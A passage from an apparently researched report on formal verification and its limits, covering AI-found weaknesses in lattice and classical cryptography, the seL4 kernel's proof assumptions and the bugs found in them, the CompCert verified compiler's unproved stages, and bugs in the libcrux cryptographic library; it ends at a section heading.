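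The key mathematics behind both the SIKE attack and the 3SUM algorithm was old. The 3SUM algorithm adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses a 1981 identity by Arnold Schönhage. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other identities and failed. Years without an attack may therefore mean only that nobody has yet combined the right two pieces of mathematics, and AI systems that know most of the literature seem well suited to finding such combinations.

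### Cryptography in use

Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST has standardised as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space and time. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, finds no practical threat at present. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way. The algorithm gains its advantage as each structured component grows, but the standards fix the component size and add more components for higher security.

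CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever matter for the standards. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that schemes based on such lattices are safe from quantum computers. An assumption deserves more trust after a stronger solver fails to break it, provided that the solver's owners report honestly how hard they tried.

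A more serious announcement came on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They disclosed that:

- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed
- they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice results
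- they pose no immediate threat to the public
- both companies told the US government and will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027.

They did not name the affected algorithms or say how much easier the attacks have become, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his precautionary advice about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", which does not identify what is broken. British officials confirmed that the discovery concerns cryptography now in use.

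The reference to underlying mathematics suggests that a hardness assumption has weakened, rather than that there is a programming error. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a supposedly hard problem has become easy, as with SIKE, or only somewhat less hard. If an attack needs 2¹⁰⁰ operations where experts had expected 2¹²⁸, longer keys may be enough, but no practical key length would have made SIKE secure.

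When a hardness assumption fails, every device that relies on it fails at the same time, however well built, whereas a detector flaw or a timing leak affects only particular products. The remedy is to depend on more than one assumption and to make algorithms easy to replace. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break all of them, and urges NIST to standardise more alternatives even if they are less efficient. The NSA also wants operators to be able to swap algorithms quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later.

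## The seL4 kernel: its stated assumptions and the bugs found in them

A proof that a program is correct depends on the compiler, the processor and whatever code nobody has verified. It does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so no new algorithm can undermine it as one undermined SIKE. The seL4 kernel's developers publish both the proofs' assumptions and the security bugs they fix, which shows how much these dependencies matter in practice.

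### What a microkernel does

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, or 10,000 to 30,000 per ten million.

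A microkernel contains only what has to run in privileged mode. Device drivers, file systems and network software run on top of it as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them apart. An attacker who takes over a network driver gets access only to what that driver could reach. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser notes that small size alone does not make a kernel secure, since commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities.

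seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that gives a program certain rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. When the system starts, the kernel hands the capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which decides how to divide it up. Whether an attacker can exploit a bug in seL4 often depends on which capabilities the attacker's program holds.

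### Functional correctness

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification says. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, defines what each system call does.
2. The executable specification, 13,000 lines, adds how the kernel does it. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
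3. The C code, 8,700 lines, is what actually runs. Programmers wrote it by hand to make it fast.

seL4's two specifications and its C code describe the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, in increasing detail. The abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready to run, or none. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues from the highest priority down. The C code implements this search with pointers and linked lists.

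The theorem is that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it allows only behaviour the higher one also allows. To prove this, Klein and colleagues defined a relation R between the states of two neighbouring descriptions. Suppose R holds between a lower state s and an upper state σ. For every step the lower description allows from s to s′, they had to show that the upper one allows a step from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If R holds at the start, it therefore holds after every step.

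In this model, programs running on the kernel may make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. It implies that no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers, as long as the assumptions hold.

Testing and everyday use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero.

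Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a step assumed without proof, on 29 July 2009.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a new kind of capability that affected less than 5% of the code, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. The proofs are now more than a million lines long.

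### Security properties and the compiled program

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. Their answer is that the specification is much shorter and simpler, so people can reason about it. Researchers went on to prove three properties of it, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes:

- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without authorisation.
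- **Availability:** a program cannot interfere with another's access to resources.
- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn information without authorisation.

Because the code refines the specification, these properties apply to the code as well. They hold only if the system is set up properly. If two programs have write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let each change the other's memory. Confidentiality holds between groups of programs called domains, which take turns on the processor according to a timetable. If the kernel could choose freely which domain runs next, its choice might reveal a secret. Until 2026, developers had to build a single fixed timetable into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, then added and verified a way to switch between several timetables.

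The proofs do not cover every processor or feature. In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the first functional correctness proof for the version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task can use, but only on RISC-V. In August, it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. No proof yet covers a kernel running on more than one processor core.

The 2009 theorem also assumed that the compiler, GCC, translates C correctly. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines, and its developers might interpret the ambiguous parts of the C language differently from the people who wrote the proof. Proving a compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert did, is one solution. The seL4 researchers instead check what GCC produces each time, a method called translation validation:

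1. One tool turns the compiled machine code into mathematical functions, using a formal description of the processor's instructions.
2. Another turns the C code, as the functional correctness proof interprets it, into functions of the same form.
3. Automatic solvers compare each pair and try to prove that the two functions always behave alike.

For the repaired midpoint calculation, low + (high − low)/2, a compiler might replace the division with a right shift by one bit. A solver can prove that the two versions agree on all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of unsigned 32-bit inputs without trying each one. A bug in GCC should make the comparison fail if it affects seL4, and is harmless otherwise.

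This check is available only for some processors and compiler settings. Two of the solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, also provide less assurance than Isabelle does.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that remain:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM, which enter and leave the kernel and control hardware directly, are correct |
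| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a consistent starting state |
| Caches and address translation | The code that manages them is correct and does not affect the kernel's own behaviour |
| Virtual memory | The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's memory to behave as modelled |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Hardware | The chip works as modelled, within its operating limits, and nobody has tampered with it |
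| Side channels (confidentiality only) | The model includes every channel through which information can flow |

Virtual memory translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations. The kernel uses it to keep programs apart, and the proof covers that part fully. But the kernel's own memory accesses go through the same translation, while the proof treats its memory as a simple list of bytes. The developers worked out by hand which conditions make this simplification safe and proved that the kernel satisfies them, but the proof assistant, Isabelle, cannot check whether they missed a condition.

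Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel. System builders therefore have to verify the driver as well, or use an IOMMU, which is extra hardware that restricts what the device can reach. Most drivers cannot do this damage because they run as ordinary programs.

The Foundation is unusually frank about the assumption on side channels, writing, "We know this not to be the case." The confidentiality theorem is still true, but it covers only the channels in the model, which include everything the kernel stores and exclude how long operations take. The designers of SSH-$NPC and of the masked chips, by contrast, did not know that their models left out the attacks that later succeeded.

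The Foundation separately notes that the proofs assume Isabelle checks them correctly, and considers a failure there very unlikely. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities even in Lean's proof checker, which needed repairs that August. Isabelle is a different program, and a bug in it would matter to seL4 only if seL4's proof relied on that bug. This is unlikely unless someone wrote the proof to exploit the bug, so the hardware assumptions are a greater concern.

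### Bugs in the assumptions

The release notes show where those worries were justified. These are some of the security bugs that the developers fixed between 2024 and 2026:

| Release | Fault | Why no proof ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 (July 2024) | Crash when a program discards cached data for a read-only page | Cache operations are an assumption |
| 13.0.0 | Use of an empty pointer when interrupting an unassigned virtual processor | Multicore virtualisation on Arm is unverified |
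| 14.0.0 (November 2025) | Crash caused by wrong records of virtual processors | Virtualisation on Intel-compatible processors is unverified |
| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | Crash during cache maintenance on an unmapped page | Cache operations are an assumption |
| 16.0.0 | One thread's register value leaks into another's | Switching between threads is an assumption |
| 16.0.0 | Escape from a virtual machine | Virtualisation on Intel-compatible processors is unverified |

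The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the crash during cache maintenance as critical. It affected every earlier version for 32-bit ARM processors, including verified ones, unless the kernel ran in the mode reserved for managing virtual machines. A program could trigger it as follows:

1. The program maps a page of memory, using a table that translates its address.
2. It removes the table. Its capability for the page is now out of date, because the address no longer leads anywhere.
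3. It asks the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the page.
4. The kernel does not check whether the page is still mapped. The processor raises a fault while running kernel code, and the whole system crashes.

The theorem did not rule this out, although Klein and colleagues had tried to assume as little as possible about the hardware. They allowed an operation such as cleaning the cache to change the device's state in any way. But they also assumed that the operation always finishes normally and never touches the kernel's memory, whereas real processors can reject a cache operation.

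The crash on 64-bit Arm processors, fixed in 2024, had the same cause. The processor required write permission for the page, and the kernel did not check for it. That failed assumption was a good reason to examine every other cache operation, but the related bug on 32-bit processors remained until 2026.

The register leak was less serious, though it also affected verified configurations. An Arm processor stores the result of an address translation in a register called PAR_EL1. The kernel did not save and restore this register when it switched between virtual machines, so one operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read.

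The virtual machine escape was much worse, although no verified configuration contained the bug. On seL4, an ordinary program called a monitor manages each virtual machine, and the rest of the system does not have to trust the monitor. A malicious monitor working with its own virtual machine could make the kernel jump to a chosen address and run any code with full privileges, breaking the isolation that people use seL4 for.

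Many people need features that seL4's proofs don't cover, such as multiple cores or Intel-compatible virtualisation. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), people generally assumed that multicore virtualisation on Arm worked, although nobody had verified it or tested it thoroughly. Verified and unverified versions are both called seL4, so it is easy to assume that the proofs apply to an unverified version.

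### How much harm could one stray write do?

Hugo V.C. (2024) asked on the project's mailing list whether attackers could use the two bugs fixed in 13.0.0 to take control of the kernel or only to halt it. Indan Zupancic replied that both would normally just halt it. One of the bugs makes the kernel read from a null pointer, which refers to memory address 0. The kernel usually has nothing at that address, so reading it stops the system. If there is memory there, the kernel reads a number from it and treats it as the ID of a processor core. If no such core exists, the kernel writes a single 1 somewhere beyond the end of a list and then hangs.

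To exploit this, an attacker would need control over the memory at address 0 and a useful target within a few kilobytes of the list. The write would also have to prevent the hang. Zupancic considered a takeover possible but very unlikely. He also said verification would have found the bug if it had covered multicore systems.

Hugo V.C. was not reassured, and described spending months in 2007 successfully exploiting a memory bug that was supposed to be almost impossible to exploit. seL4's fixed memory layout would also make any working attack very reliable. Zupancic's analysis is specific and convincing for a typical system, but it has to be repeated for each system, whereas a proof would have covered them all. Both Zupancic and Hugo V.C. treated a halt as the mild outcome, which is reasonable for a web server but not for an aircraft.

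### Whether the proved code has failed

The Foundation states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified C code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs. The verified code has about 10,000 lines, and Heiser's rule of thumb would predict 10 to 30 bugs in code of that size. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but the code, the proofs and the list of fixes are public, and none of the fixes described here contradicts its claim.

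seL4's bug record depends partly on what counts as a bug. The seL4 Foundation attributes the cache crash of 2026 to an assumption, but the fix added a check that the kernel should have made all along. The C code matched its specification, which did not require the check because cache operations cannot fail in the model. Someone whose system crashed would reasonably call the missing check a kernel bug.

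Later proofs have exposed bugs that earlier ones missed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one that Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry found independently during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm. If a monitor changed a virtual processor's timer registers at the wrong moment, the kernel could later restore the old values. Proofcraft had already completed the functional correctness proof for that architecture, so the specification probably described the same wrong behaviour, or the fault was in something the proof assumed. The developers also found several of the problems fixed in release 16.0.0 while verifying the version of the kernel that limits processor time.

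For release 17.0.0, later in 2026, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations, and fixed problems in unverified configurations. Anthropic reported some of the bugs. Attackers can use AI to search the same code, and they can use the published list of assumptions to decide where to start. The list helps defenders at least as much, since they can concentrate on a few thousand lines and leave the proved code alone.

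### Timing channels and time protection

Two programs that share a processor can communicate through its cache even if the kernel gives them no channel. One program fills the cache to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0, and the other reads the bit by timing its own memory accesses. The confidentiality theorem does not rule this out, because its model leaves out time. Speculative execution adds more such leaks. The developers left patches for Spectre and Meltdown out of seL4 8.0.0 because they had not yet verified them.

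Heiser and others have proposed that the kernel should protect time as it protects memory, an approach called time protection. It combines several measures:

- The kernel gives each domain memory that uses a different part of the shared cache, so that domains cannot push out each other's data.
- It clears the smaller caches and the branch predictors inside the core whenever it switches domains.
- It makes every switch last equally long. Clearing a cache takes longer if it holds more modified data, so the delay would otherwise reveal what the previous domain had done.

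Suppose clearing takes between 10 and 40 microseconds. If the kernel always waits until 50 have passed, the delay gives the next domain no information. This works only if the processor lets the kernel clear everything that can affect timing, which many processors do not allow, and if the developers know the longest time a switch can take.

Researchers had calculated seL4's worst-case running times for an older ARM processor, but the analysis became obsolete after Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser's group has since repeated it for open-source RISC-V processors, whose designs anyone can inspect.

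The proofs of time protection were still unfinished in 2026. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Rob Sison reports that connecting them to the C code had kept breaking the existing correctness proofs, and that a new approach removed the main cause. Sison's group has also built mechanisms meant to let one domain send data to another without opening a timing channel in the opposite direction, but has not yet proved that they work.

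### Attacks on aircraft and drones

The best practical evidence for seL4 comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On its mission computer, seL4 separated critical functions from less trusted software such as the camera software, which ran on Linux in a virtual machine.

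A red team, professional attackers hired to test the defences, started with control of the Linux virtual machine and tried to reach the rest of the computer, but failed. During a flight test in February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

Starting the attackers inside the system was a good test of the isolation stated in the integrity theorem. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. Electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO have used the kernel since 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre rejects quantum key distribution for government use, but it has worked with seL4 for ten years and pays for some of its proofs.

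Neither test shows how much of the protection came from the proofs, because the HACMS engineers introduced a verified kernel and divided the software differently at the same time. An unverified microkernel with the same division might have withstood the same attackers, who had limited time. A fairer comparison would have one red team attack both kernels, with everything else unchanged.

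## The CompCert compiler: errors outside what was proved

Where seL4's developers check GCC's output each time, the developers of CompCert proved a compiler correct once, for every program it can translate.

A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a particular processor, and an optimising compiler also rewrites the program to make it faster. A mistake in this process, called a miscompilation, can make correct source code misbehave without any warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a small example:

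```
int foo (void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return 1, even with optimisation turned off.

### What the theorem covers

Xavier Leroy started the CompCert project, which first released its compiler to the public in 2008. CompCert's manual gives the main theorem, semantic preservation. If the compiler translates a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of C improves on one of the behaviours that S allows. Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, its accesses to memory that outside devices may share, and whether and how it ends.

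A source program can allow several behaviours because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as which function to call first in f() + g(). If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the source allows both "ab" and "ba". A compiled program that always prints "ab" satisfies the theorem, but one that prints "aa" does not. The words "improves on" account for undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. The C standard permits anything to happen after that, so the theorem guarantees nothing from that point on.

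Running time is not part of observable behaviour. The theorem would therefore allow a compiler to turn branch-free code into a branch on a secret bit, as Clang did with Kyber.

For programs without undefined behaviour, the theorem amounts to

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

This is refinement, as in seL4's proofs, so properties proved of the source carry over to the compiled program. CompCert reaches its result in 15 passes, which go through eight intermediate languages. The developers proved a theorem of this form for each pass in the proof assistant Rocq and chained them together. The proof covers only part of the journey from text file to running program:

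| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program inserts other files and expands abbreviations | No |
| Front end | The compiler parses the text, works out types and simplifies some constructs | Only the parser and a type checker |
| Main compiler | 15 passes translate and optimise the program | Yes |
| Output | CompCert prints assembly code, which an external assembler and linker turn into machine code | No |

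The manual states these limits and says that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct. The theorem also depends on formal models of C and of each processor's instructions, which people wrote from the official documents.

### Testing with random programs

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs:

1. Csmith generates a program with only one correct result. To do this it has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves open.
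2. Several compilers translate the program, and each compiled version prints a number computed from its final variables.
3. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system behind the Clang compiler. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

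CompCert's silent errors were all in its unverified front end. Csmith found six, the first of them in a function that returned the value of this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but CompCert 1.6 returned 0. The comparison is between signed numbers, but if a compiler treats them as unsigned, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's rules for such conversions.

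Two further bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on how much memory one instruction can reserve. The instruction's 16-bit size field allows at most 32,768 bytes, but CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432. The assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the development version of early 2011, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They also found no bugs in its optimisation passes, where every other compiler they tested had some. This is strong evidence, because they designed Csmith to stress those passes. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so they did not test how CompCert handles these.

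John Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. In the second run he made CompCert do a lot of inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. He found no miscompilation in either run. Leroy replied that Csmith had helped by finding cases the developers had forgotten, which made the compiler stop with an internal error. The theorem permits this, since it applies only when the compiler produces a program.

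GCC and Clang made only one error between them in Regehr's two runs, but he had turned their optimisers off. Some of CompCert's reliability may therefore come from doing less than its rivals, since it omits some optimisations, such as those for loops. Even so, the code it produces generally runs twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code and only about 10% slower than GCC's code at the first optimisation level. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation on. The proof therefore seems to have allowed CompCert to optimise a good deal without the usual errors.

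Compilers without proofs still miscompile programs. *Wrong code at -O2 on x86_64-linux-gnu* (LLVM, 2026), a bug report filed by a user in July 2026, reports wrong code from LLVM's optimiser. Claude's C Compiler, which AI wrote, did far worse than established compilers. Regehr (2026) cites tests in which it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar tool.

### Two files that printed 2 instead of 0

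Large programs consist of many files. A compiler usually translates each file separately, and a linker joins the results. CompCert could work this way from early on, but its original theorem covered only programs that it compiled as a whole. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, extended the proof for version 2.4 to separate files, and in doing so found a bug. These two files, slightly shortened, expose it:

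```
// First file: a.c
int x;                     // an ordinary number
extern int* const xptr;    // a fixed pointer that another file defines

int main() {
    x = 1;
    *xptr = 0;             // store 0 wherever the pointer leads
    printf("%d\n", x + x); // show the sum
}

// Second file: b.c
extern int x;              // the number from the first file
int* const xptr = &x;
```

The second file makes xptr a pointer to x. The line `*xptr = 0` therefore sets x to 0, and the program should print 0. CompCert 2.4 went wrong while compiling a.c:

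1. Its value analysis, which works out what each variable can contain, found that xptr was a constant without a value in this file. It classified xptr as uninitialised.
2. An uninitialised pointer cannot point to x, so the analysis assumed that x was still 1 after the assignment.
3. The next step replaced x + x with 2, and the program printed 2.

If a.c were the whole program, the classification would be correct, because no other file could give xptr a value. The original theorem was therefore true. Csmith generates self-contained programs, which probably explains why the testing had missed the bug. Anyone who read the theorem closely could have seen that it did not cover linking, but Kang and colleagues point out that many users would have expected it to.

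To extend the proof, they had to show that separately compiled files, once linked, do only what the linked source files allow. By their count version 2.4 had 19 passes, and 13 of these treat each file independently of the others, so the old proofs carried over easily. The rest needed a new condition: the analysis of one file may be vaguer than an analysis of the whole program, but never more definite. For each global variable,

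result(whole program) ⊑ result(one file)

where a ⊑ b means that b is at least as cautious as a. "Uninitialised" is the most definite result, and "could be anything" is the most cautious. For xptr, the analysis of a.c alone gave "uninitialised", while the whole program gives xptr the address of x. The condition was false, and the proof could not go through until somebody changed the analysis.

CompCert 2.5 fixed the bug by ignoring the word `const` on variables that another file may define. Kang and colleagues spent less than two person-months on the whole extension, which made the proof about 3% longer. The CompCert project adopted their approach in version 2.7, in June 2016. The new theorem still applies only to files that CompCert has compiled. Most programs also use libraries that came from another compiler, and nobody has proved that code from the two compilers passes values in the same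 way.

### Where the other errors were

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything that users of the compiler have to trust without proof. It covers the official version and two modified ones, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimisations and support for the KVX processor.

Specialists often worry about Rocq itself, in which researchers have found about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think an accidental false proof is very unlikely, and the seL4 Foundation thinks the same of Isabelle. Bugs could also arise in extraction, the step in which a tool removes the proofs from the verified code and translates the rest into the programming language OCaml so that it can run. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that has made CompCert miscompile a program.

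The extracted code calls some algorithms that programmers wrote in OCaml for speed, including one that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers. The verified code can check their results, so it does not depend on their being correct. A subtler danger is that OCaml functions can behave in ways that Rocq functions cannot. In Rocq, a function always gives the same result for the same input, so one can prove that f(0) = f(0). An OCaml function can count its calls and return 1 the first time and 2 the second. Verified code that relied on the equation could then go wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé found no case of this in CompCert, but they could not rule it out completely.

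They also report no bugs from the axioms that connect the verified code to outside algorithms, but Kang and colleagues had found one in version 2.4. On some processors, CompCert converts a decimal number to a 64-bit integer by calling a helper function. An axiom stated that a piece of OCaml code made sure the user's program did not define a function with the same name, but the code never checked this. If a program defined its own version that always returned 3, converting 5.0 gave 3. The C standard reserves such names, so this result was technically legal, but the axiom was false. The developers replaced the OCaml code with a check that they wrote and proved in Rocq.

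Most of the bugs were in less exotic places:

| Unproved part | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Confused two variables with the same name when computing a size | An array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Printing of assembly code | Put the operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order | Wrong results |
| Printing of assembly code (KVX) | Printed "nand" as "and" | Every bit of the result inverted |
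| Copying of memory blocks | Tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same | Silently wrong code on four types of processor |
| Model of the processor | Omitted some registers that certain operations overwrite | Apparently none at the time |

A multiply-and-add instruction computes a × b + c. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4 it should give 10, but if the compiler's printing code moves the 2 to the end, the result is 14. The verified part of the compiler had chosen the right instruction, but a few lines of printing code then wrote its inputs in the wrong order.

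The processor model did not record that some operations used the register holding a function's return address as scratch space. A common optimisation leaves the return address in that register while a function runs, if the function calls no others. If someone had later added this optimisation for the affected processors, Rocq would have accepted the correctness proof even though some compiled functions would have lost their return addresses.

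The release notes *CompCert 3.5* (2019) from AbsInt, which sells the compiler, describe two similar mistakes in the models of PowerPC and x86 processors. The generated code happened to be right, but the developers had proved it correct "against the wrong specification".

Monniaux and Boulmé found that none of the problems lay in the verified parts, and that most were in the final stage, which expands and prints instructions. They blame tedious work and a lack of systematic tests. They think academics give more attention to axioms and extraction than the record of bugs justifies. Testing suits the final stage well, because a compiler prints a limited list of instructions and somebody can test each one. The developers found the "nand" bug by compiling random programs. Optimisations can interact in far too many ways to test them all, and the proof has been most valuable there.

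### CompCert in 2026

Recent bugs follow the same pattern. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, lists two errors in unverified code, one in how the front end handled `switch` statements and one in the arithmetic it performs during compilation. A third bug, probably in the unverified final stage, produced unsupported instructions for some memory accesses on 64-bit ARM processors.

In March 2026 CompCert passed the qualification process for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. The project says this was the first time a manufacturer could count the use of a particular compiler towards the certification of critical flight software.

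Some users are also reducing the unproved part. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut down nuclear reactors safely. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, and a program turns it into C code. A second program, which shares no code with the first, compares the C code with the diagram. CompCert compiles the code only after this check, and without any of its unproved extensions.

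The generated C code copies many small blocks of data, and CompCert did this slowly. It used the unverified memory-copying routine where Monniaux and Boulmé had reported the bug on four types of processor. Speeding up that routine would have added complicated code without a proof. Berard and Kreckel instead moved the choice of copying instructions into the verified part of a modified CompCert, as Monniaux and Boulmé had recommended. A simple translation, with one case for each kind of copy, remains outside the proof.

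They also changed the compiler to merge neighbouring copies. In measurements on 82 of Framatome's control processors, the functions that distribute input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Rearranging the variables in the C code raised this to 1.90. The new version had not yet entered Framatome's regular toolchain, and the company will continue to test complete control systems even after it does.

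## Verified libraries in 2026: libcrux and lean-zip

CompCert's manual lists the compiler's unverified stages. In early 2026, users of libcrux, a cryptographic library in the messaging app Signal and in projects at Google, had no reliable list of this kind. The library's documentation described some modules as verified although the automatic checks skipped their proofs.

Cryspen developed libcrux. According to its *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), the company spun off its cryptographic engineering as CE Labs in June 2026, and Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq. Later versions of the criticism therefore refer to CE Labs, but the dispute began with Cryspen.

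Cryspen's engineers write newer algorithms directly in the programming language Rust. These include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standardised forms of Kyber and Dilithium. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F\*, a language for programs and their proofs, and F\* uses the automatic solver Z3 for most of the proof work. To save time while a proof is unfinished or slow, developers can tell F\* to admit a module, which means accepting its theorems without checking them.

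*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software.

### A byte-order bug in Signal

*Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, October 2025) announced a new part of Signal's protocol that keeps replacing the keys during a conversation, using ML-KEM to resist quantum computers. In ML-KEM, one person sends a public key and the other replies with a ciphertext that contains a fresh secret. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that this ciphertext has two parts, and that the person replying can compute the first before having the complete public key. Most libraries produce both parts in one step, so Cryspen wrote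 an incremental interface to libcrux for Signal.

libcrux contains several versions of the same algorithm, some tuned for particular processors, and the incremental interface handled byte order inconsistently across them. Computers store a large number as several bytes, whose order is a matter of convention. The number 1,000 consists of the bytes 3 and 232, since 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000. A program that reads them in the opposite order gets 232 × 256 + 3, or 59,395. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, the inconsistency led to decryption failures for Signal users on several operating systems until Cryspen fixed it.

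A test that encrypts and decrypts on one machine can easily miss such a bug, because both steps use the same byte order. A proof that all versions produce the same bytes would have caught it, but the faulty code was outside the verified part of the library. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* had described the Rust implementation as formally verified for functional correctness, in a sentence that did not distinguish the verified parts from the rest.

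Some of the other bugs in unverified code could have helped an attacker. hpke-rs counted messages with a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then have reused its nonces, which with common ciphers lets an attacker forge messages or recover their contents. In another case, a single malformed message crashed the program because the line that would have handled the error properly was commented out.

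A third bug disabled a check on ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a verifier must reject any signature containing a number of 130,994 (131,072 − 78) or more. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) shows that the code doubled 131,072 before subtracting 78, which raised the limit to 262,066. The format cannot represent numbers above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. An honest signer never produces a signature with numbers that large, but a malicious one could make a signature that libcrux accepted and other programs refused.

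### Wrong specifications and a false lemma

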